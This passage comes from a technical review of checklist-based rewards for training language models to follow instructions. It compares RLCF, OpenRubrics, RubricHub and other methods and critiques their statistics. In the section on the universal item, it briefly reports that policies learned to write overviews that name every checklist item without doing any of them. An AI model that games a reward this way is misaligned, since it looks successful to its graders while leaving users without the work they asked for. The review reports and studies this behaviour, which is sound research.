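The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generates two responses to each instruction, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response. RLCF keeps only the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on any single checklist item. Responses A and B differ most on the item about commas, by 55 points. If each of the 130,000 instructions yields a pair, about 52,000 pairs remain, and DPO trains the policy on them for two epochs.

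The filter ignores the weights, so a large difference on a minor item can keep a pair whose total scores are almost equal. This seems to matter little. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried filtering by the difference in total score, and the trained models performed about the same on FollowBench and InFoBench unless the filter removed most of the data. When either filter discarded 90% of the pairs, scores fell sharply. The researchers conclude that training benefits from some pairs that are hard to tell apart, but having far fewer pairs could explain the drop by itself. In either case, the filter is probably not the main reason RLCF works.

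According to the conference version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when they trained off-policy, on responses they hadn't generated. The researchers have released WildChecklists, their models and their code.

### The universal item

In early experiments, policies sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can mention everything on the checklist without doing any of it. To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist, with a weight of 100. This item requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. They borrowed the idea from Sun and colleagues, who had fixed a similar problem in 2023 by adding three handwritten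 instructions to a reward model.

Suppose response C to the sky instruction is "This text explains to a young reader how sunlight and air make the sky look blue." It contains no commas and uses simple words, and a lenient judge might give it 70 for the explanation. With 90 for suitability and 100 for the comma item, it would score 86.4 and beat response B. If response C got 10 points on the universal item and response B got 95, their scores would become 66.0 and 81.3, and response B would win.

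The universal item tests both relevance and tone, which breaks the rule that an item should test a single thing. It also makes RLCF a little like a whole-response judge. It carries 27% of the total weight in the sky example (100 of 375 points), and more on shorter checklists. The researchers don't report results without it, so it isn't clear how much of RLCF's improvement depends on it.

### Do sample responses improve checklists?

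Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two ways of writing checklists by generating both kinds for InFoBench's instructions. They rated the checklists for 50 easy instructions by hand and had GPT-4o rate the checklists for all 500, without telling it which method had produced each one.

| Measure (%) | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
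| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One requirement per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Better checklist of the two | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Both evaluations favored the candidate-based checklists overall, though the researchers' manual evaluation did so by only 28 wins to 19. The paper says the two evaluations agree on the direction of the differences, but they disagree on comprehensiveness, which the researchers rated higher for the candidate-based checklists and GPT-4o rated lower.

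The training results separate the methods more clearly. The researchers trained one policy with each kind of checklist:

| Policy | IFEval: prompt, loose | IFEval: prompt, strict | IFEval: instruction, loose | IFEval: instruction, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench: soft rate | FollowBench: hard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
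| Direct checklists | 74.3 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

Training with direct checklists raised the InFoBench score by 6.2 points but lowered all four IFEval scores, taking their average from 77.3 to 75.8. (The paper reports this average as 76.9, which doesn't match its own columns.) Training with candidate-based checklists raised the IFEval average from 77.3 to 78.6, which is 2.8 points higher than with direct checklists.

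Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations. Candidate-based items may be more detailed and objective. They may also contain more new information for a policy that already follows instructions fairly well, because direct items tend to repeat the instruction. InFoBench's questions break down each instruction much as a direct checklist does, which may be why direct checklists did so well on that benchmark.

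The comparison uses one training run per method, and the researchers mention moderate variance on IFEval between their trained models. Zhou and Tan (2026) didn't find the same advantage in a small independent check. In *AutoChecklist*, they reimplemented several published methods and tested two of them on 100 preference pairs from RewardBench, using GPT-5-mini to write the checklists and GPT-5 to score the responses.

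TICK, a direct method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, scored the preferred response higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10. RLCF's candidate-based method, in a version without a reference answer, scored it higher in 70 and lower in 16. The difference is too small to show that TICK is better. The test also involved no training and measured agreement with general preferences rather than how well responses follow constraints. But the results suggest that sample responses help less, or not at all, when a stronger model writes the checklist.

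### The cost of grading

Grading takes far more compute than any other part of RLCF. A checklist with five items plus the universal one needs 300 judge scores for a single pair of responses (6 items × 2 responses × 25 scores each), and the filter then discards 60% of the pairs. Grading the whole dataset took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Training on the remaining pairs took about 3 hours on a similar machine.

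Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the procedure with fewer samples per item:

| Judge samples per item | Grading time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Reducing the number of samples from 25 to 5 cuts the time by more than half but by less than a factor of five, presumably because the software processes each prompt once and reuses that work for all of its samples. If the samples are independent, the random error in an item's mean score grows by a factor of $\sqrt{25/5}$, or about 2.2.

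IFEval and InFoBench scores were about the same with any number of samples. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and scores for content and situation constraints got significantly worse. The judge's scores probably vary more on ambiguous constraints like these, so a mean of 5 is more likely to rank the wrong response first. For instructions with mostly clear-cut constraints, 5 samples look like a good compromise.

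### OpenRubrics: learning from preferences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, write checklists from responses whose ranking is already known. A language model receives an instruction with a preferred and a rejected response, and lists criteria that explain the preference. It divides them into hard rules, which the instruction states, and principles, which are general qualities of a good response. For an instruction to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the hard rules include the paragraph limit and the use of strong imagery, and the principles include original expressions and a consistent tone. ("Hard" here means explicit. It doesn't mean that a program can check the rule, as it does for Peng and colleagues.)

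The same language model is then given the checklist and picks the better of the two responses. The researchers discard the checklist if the model picks the rejected response. This filter is fairly weak because a useless checklist would still pass half of the time if it left the model guessing. The model may also pick the right response without using the checklist.

Liu and colleagues used the surviving data to finetune two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a checklist for a new instruction without seeing any responses, and the other uses that checklist to pick the better of two responses. Together they took 131 seconds to judge 100 examples, so they should need much less compute than a 72-billion-parameter judge that scores every item 25 times.

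The researchers used these verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and compared the result with RLCF:

| Training | IFEval, average of four | InFoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 (81.5 when rerun) | 28.2 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.5 | 83.0 | 30.3 |

The differences are small, and the ranking on InFoBench depends on which RLCF score is used. OpenRubrics also changes the judge and the training data for the checklist writer, so the comparison can't show whether its checklists are better. It does suggest that two 8-billion-parameter models can replace RLCF's large judge without much loss.

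### RubricHub: longer and harder checklists

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built about 110,000 checklists covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. They found that checklists written from the instruction alone often become generic or drift away from what responses actually contain. Their process has three stages:

1. A model writes a checklist using a reference response and a set of principles for good checklists, such as testing one thing per item.
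2. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do the same, and a model merges their lists and removes duplicates.
3. A model compares two excellent responses and adds items that distinguish an exceptional response from a merely good one.

For example, if a checklist has an item on whether code is correct, the last stage might add one on whether the code handles an edge case efficiently. The finished checklists average more than 30 items per instruction in writing and medicine. They are also hard to satisfy. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 out of 1.

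Li and colleagues finetuned two Qwen3 base models on GPT-5.1 responses that scored well on the checklists, then used the checklists as a reward in reinforcement learning. Programs graded the items they could verify, and a language model graded the rest.

| Base model | IFEval: base | IFEval: finetuned | IFEval: after RL | IFBench: base | IFBench: finetuned | IFBench: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
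| Qwen3-4B | 34.9 | 72.6 | 91.4 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 51.4 |

These gains are large, but the instruction-following prompts come from IFTrain, and Pyatkin and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached 44.6% to 54.1% on IFBench with rule-based checks alone. The RubricHub results therefore don't show that the generated items improved IFBench scores, though those items may have protected the quality of the answers.

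The evidence for the three stages comes from medicine. Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on checklists from each version of the process. With checklists that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step, the model scored 60.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written checklists. Adding the reference response and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging lists from several models raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder items raised it to 66.2. Each stage seems to help a little, but the gains may be smaller for everyday instructions, whose constraints are usually more explicit than the requirements for good medical advice.

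Training with checklist items that subtract points for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The researchers attribute the drop to the grader, which is less accurate on these items.

### Other ways to generate checklists

More carefully written checklists also did better in other experiments, with some caveats. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares checklists that Qwen3-32B writes in one call with checklists from a longer process that discovers criteria and then consolidates them. After finetuning and reinforcement learning with matched budgets, a Qwen3-4B policy scored 0.766 on WritingBench with the one-call checklists and 0.863 with those from the longer process. Most of that gap had appeared after finetuning, before reinforcement learning, so it isn't only an effect of the reward.

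*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that elaborate prompts for writing a checklist in one pass, including TICK's, work only slightly better than simply asking for a checklist. Models trained specifically to write checklists did well on some evaluation sets and poorly on others, which is a reason for caution about OpenRubrics' approach. The paper's own method revises a checklist repeatedly and uses synthetic pairs of better and worse responses to decide which version to keep.

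*QUBRIC* (2026) compares a response from a stronger teacher model with one from the policy in training. Its prompt turns explicit constraints, and anything the teacher does better, into critical checklist items. Each item must include the facts needed to grade it, so that the grader doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. The prompt also treats content shared by both responses as probably essential, which could turn a habit common to both models into a requirement.

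These methods are hard to rank. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that papers in this area use different base models, benchmarks and training methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable. It also notes that writing a separate checklist for every instruction adds cost and delay, and suggests caching checklists or using smaller local judges.

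### Revising checklists during training

A fixed checklist becomes less informative as the policy improves. If every response in a GRPO group gets full marks on an item, the item adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the update, even though the grader still has to score it.

*RARE* (2026) replaces such items during training with new ones that target the remaining differences in quality. It rescores the same responses on the new items before updating the policy, so the same checklist applies to every response in a group. Each new item has the same maximum number of points as the one it replaces, so the reward stays on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) changes checklists less readily, adding an item only if the policy's two responses get identical answers on the existing checklist and the checklist covers none of the failures that a language model can find in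 them.

Other methods train the checklist writer too. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a single model learns to answer instructions and to write checklist items, and it earns rewards for items that distinguish between responses. A copy of the model frozen before training screens the items, and a separate frozen grader scores the responses.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracks how checklists change when the checklist writer and the policy train together. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of items that name a quality without saying what would satisfy it fell from 20.9% to 9.9%. The share that state a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a math problem about a rectangle, a checklist from midway through training names the exact equation the solution should reach, which makes partial credit easier to grade. More specific items are easier to check, but these counts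 don't show whether the items are correct. Shan and Shao warn that this joint training can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift from what users want.

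## How consistently each source improves models across benchmarks

A reward source can improve a policy on one benchmark and make it worse on another. For example, rule-based checks raised IFEval and IFBench scores a lot, but Yoon and colleagues found improvements in only 14 of 45 comparisons on broader benchmarks. To see whether other sources are more consistent, researchers need to train the same policy on the same prompts and change only the source. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does this with five sources and five benchmarks. The results favor checklists, but some differences are too small to trust.

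### Five sources with the same policy and prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on responses to the same WildChat instructions. Each run used a different source to choose the better response in each pair: the Skywork reward model, ArmoRM, the UltraFeedback-style judge (which averages four ratings), the single-score judge, or RLCF's checklists. The runs were short, at roughly 100 weight updates if about 52,000 pairs remain after filtering, since they trained for two epochs in batches of 1,024 pairs. The training settings were the same except in the UltraFeedback run, where the researchers lowered the final learning rate because this gave slightly better results.

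The table shows each policy's score change in percentage points, except for consistent satisfaction levels, which run from 0 to 5. Arena-Hard's style-controlled win rate adjusts for length and formatting.

| Score | Before | Skywork | ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Single-score judge | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: prompt, loose | 75.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| IFEval: prompt, strict | 72.5 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −3.4 | −3.6 | +0.1 |
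| IFEval: instruction, loose | 81.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.3 |
| IFEval: instruction, strict | 79.9 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | +3.9 | +5.4 | +1.9 | −2.0 | +6.0 |
| FollowBench: soft rate | 82.6 | −3.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| FollowBench: hard rate | 71.4 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −1.3 or +1.2 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
| FollowBench: consistent levels | 3.05 | −0.17 | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.25 |
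| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | +3.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.3 | +3.3 |
| Arena-Hard: style-controlled | 42.8 | +7.5 | +3.6 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | +11.3 | +4.1 | +0.2 | −4.7 | +2.7 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled | 36.2 | +5.3 | +1.9 | +2.5 | −2.8 | +0.9 |

RLCF raised all 12 scores. Skywork raised seven, ArmoRM five, UltraFeedback five or six, and the single-score judge only one. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that RLCF is the only source that helps on every benchmark.

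On IFEval and the win-rate benchmarks, Skywork produced the largest gain and, except for the single-score judge's drop on AlpacaEval, the largest loss. It raised AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 44.8%, about four times RLCF's gain, but lowered strict prompt-level IFEval from 72.5% to 68.0% and FollowBench's hard rate from 71.4% to 69.5%.

On the loose version of IFEval, however, which allows bold text and an extra first or last line, Skywork's policy improved. Its strict prompt-level score was 2.5 points below the loose one before training and 7.8 points below after, so the policy probably learned to add introductions, closing remarks or markdown to responses that would otherwise pass the strict version. These additions matter if another program has to parse the output, but much less in an ordinary chat. Judged by the loose scores alone, Skywork appears to help on four of the five benchmarks.

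Access to a 72-billion-parameter model also doesn't explain RLCF's gains by itself. Finetuning the same policy to imitate that model's responses lowered the policy's InFoBench score from 78.1% to 73.5%, its Arena-Hard win rate from 51.3% to 32.6%, and the average of its four IFEval scores from 77.3% to 69.8%.

The UltraFeedback entry for FollowBench's hard rate has two values because the preprint's figures are inconsistent. The preprint gives the average across the five levels as 72.6%, but the rates it lists for those levels average 70.1%. The rates at levels 3, 4 and 5 (62.4%, 63.5% and 54.9%) are identical to those in the next row, for the single-score judge, which is almost certainly a copying error.

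The soft rates in the same row help narrow down the true average. For the starting policy and the other policies trained from it, the hard rate at levels 3 to 5 is on average 14 to 18 points below the soft rate. If the same holds for UltraFeedback, its true average would be between about 70% and 72%, which means little change or a small loss. Readers who want to cite this number may want to check a later version of the paper.

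### Which changes are larger than the noise

IFEval has 541 prompts. If a policy's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{541}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. RLCF's gain of 0.1 points on the strict prompt-level score corresponds to a single additional prompt, 393 correct instead of 392. On this score, "improves" really means "doesn't get worse".

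A comparison of two policies on the same prompts is more precise than this standard error suggests, because many prompts are easy or hard for both. What matters is how many outcomes change. If $b$ prompts go from failing to passing after training and $c$ prompts go from passing to failing, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. The paper doesn't report $b$ and $c$ separately, but the scores determine their difference. The calculation below assumes that between 60 and 100 of the 541 prompts changed outcome, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 to 1.8 points.

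| Prompt-level score | Net change in prompts | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| RLCF, loose | +12 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ArmoRM, strict | −12 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| UltraFeedback, strict | −18 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Single-score judge, strict | −19 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Skywork, strict | −24 | 2.4 to 3.1 |

A difference is usually taken seriously if it is at least about two standard errors. By that standard, Skywork's loss on strict IFEval is probably real, but RLCF's gain on loose IFEval could easily be chance. These standard errors only measure variation from the choice of prompts. Repeating the training would add more variation, and the researchers attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise.

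The evidence for RLCF is much stronger on InFoBench. With 2,250 questions, the standard error of a score near 78% would be 0.9 points if the answers were independent. One bad response can fail several questions, so they aren't independent, but even if all questions about an instruction passed or failed together, the standard error would be only 1.9 points. RLCF's gain of 6.0 points and ArmoRM's gain of 5.4 are both well above that, but the difference between them is only 0.6 points.

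The FollowBench results are less clear. RLCF's gain of 3.9 points on the hard rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because a single score has a standard error of about 2 points. This estimate assumes about 535 prompts in total, as implied by the steps between possible scores, and only four categories (format, style, situation and content), whose mean matches the averages in the paper. The win-rate benchmarks also have standard errors of about 2 points, since AlpacaEval has 805 queries and Arena-Hard has 500. Skywork's gain of 11.3 points on AlpacaEval is therefore hard to doubt, unlike RLCF's length-controlled gain of 0.9.

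Rising on all five benchmarks is better evidence than any of the small gains alone. Suppose a source had no effect and each benchmark was equally likely to go up or down. It would rise on all five once in 32 tries, or about 3% of the time. But Viswanathan and colleagues tested five sources, and at least one of five useless sources would manage this about 15% of the time. (RLCF clearly isn't useless, given its InFoBench result, so this calculation only bears on the claim that it helps everywhere.)

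The results therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's. RLCF clearly improved scores on one benchmark, probably improved them on one or two others, and had no measurable losses. Skywork, UltraFeedback and the single-score judge each probably lowered strict IFEval scores. ArmoRM is less clear because all its losses are small enough to be noise. The argument for RLCF over ArmoRM rests on a direct comparison, in which RLCF scores 4.9 points higher on FollowBench's hard rate, 3.8 higher on Arena-Hard and 3.5 higher on loose prompt-level IFEval.

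### Results by type of constraint

Viswanathan and colleagues also break down FollowBench's hard rate by type of constraint:

| Policy | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Imitating the 72B model | 61.3 | 85.3 | 80.0 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
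| RLCF | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

(The paper gives the average for the imitating policy as 69.9% elsewhere, without explaining the difference.)

RLCF helped most with content constraints, which narrow the range of valid answers to an open-ended question. In the paper's example, a user asks how solid economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, and wants the answer to consider inflation. A fluent response about interest rates could still fail this constraint by ignoring inflation.

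The researchers explain this result in terms of attention. A checklist has an item for each requirement, so the policy can't get full marks if it ignores one. A reward model or whole-response judge may give a high score to a response that handles only part of the instruction well, which would teach the policy to attend selectively. The results from the two reward models fit this explanation. Training with either one improved the policy on format and style, which are easy to see, but made it worse on situation and content, which require reading the instruction more closely.

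However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. The content category seems to have 125 prompts, so the rise from 60.0% to 66.4% means eight more correct responses, and Skywork's fall means nine fewer. The standard error of a single score in this category is 4.4 points. The policy that imitated the 72-billion-parameter model also got slightly worse on content, although its training used no reward.

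If Skywork had taught the policy to follow some constraints and ignore others, its losses should also grow as constraints accumulate. FollowBench adds one constraint per level, and the changes in the hard rate don't show this:

| Source | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −7.8 | +0.5 | −4.9 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| ArmoRM | −1.0 | +2.3 | −3.3 | +1.7 | −4.7 |
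| RLCF | +1.2 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +2.9 | +7.4 |

Skywork's largest loss was at level 1, where prompts have only one constraint, and it gained slightly at levels 4 and 5. RLCF's largest gain was at level 5, as the explanation predicts. Each level has roughly 100 prompts, so each of these numbers is uncertain by several points.

The InFoBench results raise similar doubts. Instructions in its hard set average more than twice as many requirements as those in its easy set, so a policy that attends to only some requirements should do badly there. Yet the policy trained with Skywork gained 6.4 points on the hard set and lost 1.7 on the easy set. The one trained with ArmoRM gained 7.1 points on the hard set and 1.5 on the easy set, almost matching RLCF's gains of 8.0 and 1.5. The hard-set gains may be partly a recovery, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76.0%, slightly below the 77.4% of the base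 model it was built from. Even so, training with these reward models didn't make the policy worse at meeting long lists of requirements on this benchmark.

Training with checklists may still make a policy pay more attention to the whole instruction. Researchers could test this directly by removing one constraint from a prompt and measuring how much the response changes, before and after training with each source.

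### Other starting models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its developer's own instruction training. When Viswanathan and colleagues applied RLCF to the base version of the same model instead, the results were less consistent. They compared it with ordinary finetuning on WildChat conversations:

| Score | Base model | Finetuned on WildChat | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four | 38.7 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
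| InFoBench | 74.8 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| FollowBench: soft rate | 56.8 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
| FollowBench: hard rate | 38.8 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| FollowBench: consistent levels | 1.20 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Arena-Hard: style-controlled | 24.1 | 8.8 | 21.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 8.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled | 9.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

RLCF improved the base model on four benchmarks but not on Arena-Hard, where the plain win rate barely changed and the style-controlled win rate fell by 2.5 points. RLCF also scored 4.1 points below finetuning on FollowBench's hard rate. A version of RLCF without program checks avoided the drop on Arena-Hard, scoring 23.1%, and almost matched finetuning on FollowBench.

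The claim that RLCF improves every benchmark is therefore limited to a model that can already follow instructions. This isn't a serious problem in practice, because developers usually finetune a base model before they run reinforcement learning. The limit also makes sense, because when both responses in a pair are poor, a checklist can only identify the better one, while finetuning gives the model examples of good responses.

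RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, but the abstract of the conference version gives no scores for them and reports improvement on every benchmark only for Qwen. The improvements still suggest that RLCF's success isn't only due to its judge and original policy both being Qwen models.

### Later tests of checklist rewards

Three later experiments trained policies with checklist rewards and tested them on AdvancedIF, whose judge also applies a checklist to each response.

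*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Each prompt has a checklist of 10 to 40 items (median 19), far more than RLCF's checklists usually have.

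The experts tested every item on the language model that would grade it. They graded a reference response by hand and checked that the model gave the same verdict, then edited the response to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the model's verdict changed too. This exposed vague wording. For example, one item asked for a poem without alliteration, and the model counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert rewrote the item to define poetic alliteration.

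Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking, on about 900 of the prompts. The reward was the share of items met, and GPT-5-mini was the grader. Besides AdvancedIF, they tested the policy on the prompts they had held out and on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, items met | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
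| AdvancedIF, single-turn | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| MultiChallenge, staying consistent with itself | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| MultiChallenge, using information from earlier turns | 59.5 | 65.3 |

On the held-out prompts, the trained policy scored within half a point of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which is about 60 times larger. But the larger model wasn't trained on this dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that the two are equally capable in general.

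The improvement in multi-turn conversations is more surprising because every training prompt was a single turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt is the same skill as keeping track of requirements that accumulate over a conversation. A system prompt, for example, sets constraints that apply to every turn. Mehta and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. They also report only one training run, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain. But AdvancedIF has more than 1,600 prompts, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 8.4-point gain on that benchmark.

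Mehta and colleagues also describe training a much larger policy, the 355-billion-parameter GLM 4.6, with expert checklists that graded office tasks in a simulated company. Its score on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tool-use benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. Those benchmarks don't measure instruction following in the usual sense, but the gains suggest that the benefits of checklist rewards aren't limited to small policies.

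He et al., who created AdvancedIF, also developed a training method called RIFL. It pairs human-written prompts with generated checklists, and a language model finetuned to grade checklist items supplies the reward. According to Mehta et al., RIFL raised the AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. They note that their own gain was larger even though AdvancedIF was new to their policy, whereas RIFL's training data resembled the benchmark. They also acknowledge that the starting models and training processes differ, so this comparison can't show that expert-written checklists are better than generated ones.

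Finetuning the grader seems to matter for RIFL. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.728 against human verdicts, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary prompted judge. (F1 combines how often the grader's positive verdicts are right with how many of the true positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

A smaller experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had more modest results. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 80% of a set of 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, which had an average of 7.4 expert-written items each. To keep the cost down, they updated only a small set of added weights. Gemini 3 Flash graded each item separately, and the grading for 50 training steps cost about $12 in total.

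The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On the other 81 prompts, the average rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, and the number of responses that met every item rose from 21 to 30. Responses became a third shorter.

But Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint because it scored highest of ten on those same 81 prompts, which inflates the gain. The policy had also trained on judgments from the same model that scored it. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, and a difference that large would often occur by chance (p = 0.24). The policy may therefore have improved slightly or not at all.

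Rao and Callison-Burch also tested the policy on IFEval. Accuracy stayed the same or rose for eight of nine groups of constraints, with the largest gains on punctuation (4.5 points) and detectable content (3.8 points), but the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.28). On AdvancedIF itself, style, phrasing and format items improved most, while some content and factual items remained unsolved. By contrast, Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklists helped most with content.

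Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Rao and Callison-Burch compared checklists with another reward source under matched conditions, and comparing results across papers is a poor substitute. Mehta and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B with thinking at 34.1% on the single-turn part of AdvancedIF before training, while Yoon and colleagues measured it at 41.1%. This 7-point difference is larger than the 6 points that Mehta and colleagues' policy gained there.

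In Yoon and colleagues' tests, rule-based checks alone raised the same model's AdvancedIF score from 41.1% to 44.6%, and CALIF raised it to 46.2%. Gains on the benchmark therefore don't necessarily require checklists when the policy generates reasoning before its answer.

### Do sources help most on benchmarks that score the same way?

The results may be mixed because a policy improves most on benchmarks that score responses the way its reward did. IFEval, FollowBench and AlpacaEval can test this because IFEval uses programs, FollowBench uses verdicts on single constraints, and AlpacaEval compares whole responses. The row for rule-based checks uses the Tülu 3 8B DPO policy, with IFEval and AlpacaEval results from Pyatkin and colleagues and FollowBench results from Yoon and colleagues. The other rows use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and strict prompt-level IFEval scores.

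| Reward source | IFEval | FollowBench hard rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | +11.1 | −6.4 | −12.2 |
| Skywork | −4.5 | −1.9 | +11.3 |
| ArmoRM | −2.3 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| UltraFeedback | −3.4 | uncertain | +0.2 |
| Single-score judge | −3.6 | −1.1 | −4.7 |
| RLCF | +0.1 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

In most of the table, rule-based checks helped most on benchmarks scored by programs, reward models on those that measure overall preference, and checklists on those that score each constraint separately. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it used a different policy, different prompts and GRPO instead of DPO.

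ComplexBench provides a cleaner test because the responses and the judge stay the same and only the scoring questions change. These are the average effects of rule-based rewards across Yoon and colleagues' five starting configurations:

| Type of question | Average change | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Format | +2.6 | 4 of 5 |
| Meaning | −3.9 | 0 of 5 |
| Word usage | −4.3 | 0 of 5 |
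| Usefulness and accuracy | −6.3 | 0 of 5 |

Performance improved only on format, the closest match to the training programs. Rule-based rewards beat CALIF in just four of 45 comparisons, all on format. Performance on word usage declined even though the training programs check many constraints on keywords and individual words, which suggests that a reward and a benchmark can cover the same topic but use different criteria for a good response.

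The single-score judge is the main exception to the pattern. It lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.7 points, even though AlpacaEval also uses a language model's overall verdict. This is probably because the judge's scores contained too little information to label pairs reliably, as with the gibberish translation that it scored 100. ArmoRM is a partial exception, since its largest gain was on InFoBench, which scores requirements one at a time.

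Scoring items separately seems to matter more than how the reward combines them. RLCF gives partial credit, as FollowBench's soft rate does, but it raised the hard rate more than the soft rate (3.9 points against 1.8). In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the average score rose by 3.9 points and the share of responses that met every item rose by 11 points. These gaps are partly arithmetic, because a response that goes from meeting four of five constraints to all five gains 20 points on its soft score and 100 on its hard score.

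The pattern could also explain RLCF's consistency more simply than attention does. RLCF's reward includes program checks like IFEval's, item-by-item judgments like InFoBench's, and a universal item on relevance and tone that resembles an overall preference. A reward that partly matches every benchmark should produce some improvement on all of them and the largest improvement on only a few. RLCF did worse than Skywork on all four win-rate scores, and worse than UltraFeedback and ArmoRM on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

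Scores on benchmarks that resemble the reward are therefore weak evidence of broad improvement. This applies equally to the AdvancedIF experiments, where checklists supplied both the reward and the score, and to IF-RLVR's results on IFBench. A developer who trains on checklists can learn more from a strict IFEval score and a length-controlled win rate, while one who trains on program checks needs a benchmark that measures whether answers are useful.

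## Choosing between programs and language models as graders

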